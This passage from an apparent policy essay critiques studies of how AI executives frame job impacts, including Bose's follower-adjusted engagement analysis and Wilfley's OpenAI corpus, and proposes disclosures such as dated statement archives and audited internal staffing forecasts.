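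However, the average capital post came from an account with 9.31 times as many followers. Bose adjusted for this by dividing each post's engagement by the logarithm of the account's follower count, which reduced the gap only to 2.69 times. This adjustment has little effect because the logarithms of the two average follower counts, 6.7 million and 725,000, are 15.7 and 13.5. Dividing by the follower count itself reverses the result, giving labour posts about three times as much engagement per follower. That probably overcorrects, since large accounts usually get less engagement per follower. In a regression that controlled for followers, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.056). Bose also found no significant difference in a sample of 392 posts collected by keyword, or on Reddit.

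The sample is also narrower than it looks. Bose chose ten accounts for each side, but many supplied no posts. The average follower count for the labour posts is exactly 725,000, the same as that of the largest labour account, which belongs to the technology journalist Trung Phan. The average can be that high only if all 35 posts were Phan's. The capital posts came from Altman and Sundar Pichai, so the main result compares two chief executives of famous companies with one journalist.

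Even if done perfectly, that study would measure attention rather than framing, because Bose sorted accounts instead of statements. A post in which Altman warned of job losses would count as optimistic. A study of framing should still measure attention, because a warning seen by 500 people doesn't offset a reassurance seen by 5 million.

Wilfley and colleagues built a much more complete collection for OpenAI and published their code. At least two researchers discussed unclear cases, but the team reports no measure of how well coders agreed when working separately. They also studied only OpenAI, mostly by counting words, so they can't tell whether its preference for "safety" over "ethics" is common across the industry.

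The main gap in the evidence is that researchers have no large archive of AI companies' internal documents. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal ExxonMobil documents, obtained from journalists, an outside archive and the company itself. On AI and jobs, the public has a few leaked plans, an old pitch deck and some court exhibits, mostly from different companies. That is too little to compare any one company's private and public statements.

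Another difficulty is that economists have not agreed on how AI affects jobs, so researchers can't classify an executive's optimism in 2026 as unreasonable from its date alone. Supran and Oreskes could treat some doubts about climate change as unreasonable after 1995 because the climate panel had reached a conclusion.

### What companies could disclose

Companies could make all four tests easier, most simply by publishing a complete, dated archive of their leaders' public statements, including transcripts and the old versions of changed web pages. Supran and Oreskes asked ExxonMobil for something similar, a full online database of its advertorials in every newspaper. This would take an AI company little work, since most of the material is already public but scattered.

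Executives could also attach a probability and a date to each forecast about jobs and explain any change. For example, one might write, "Last year I said there was a 40 percent chance that unemployment would reach 10 percent by 2030. I now say 25 percent, because our customers are adopting AI more slowly than I expected." Others could then check how quickly customers were adopting AI, and score the forecast in 2030.

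To let others compare their words with their actions, companies could report how much of their pledged money they have paid out, what position they take on each bill they lobby on, and how many junior and senior people they hire. A company that tells investors how large its market is could also say how much of that market is wages that employers now pay.

Internal forecasts would be the most valuable disclosure and the hardest to get. A company won't reveal its current plans to competitors, but it could give an outside auditor its yearly forecast of how its products will affect customers' staffing, for release three years later. Employees who know the public will eventually read the forecast may write it to look good, so the auditor should collect the version the company used to set its budget and sales targets, because a company that falsified those numbers would also be misleading itself.
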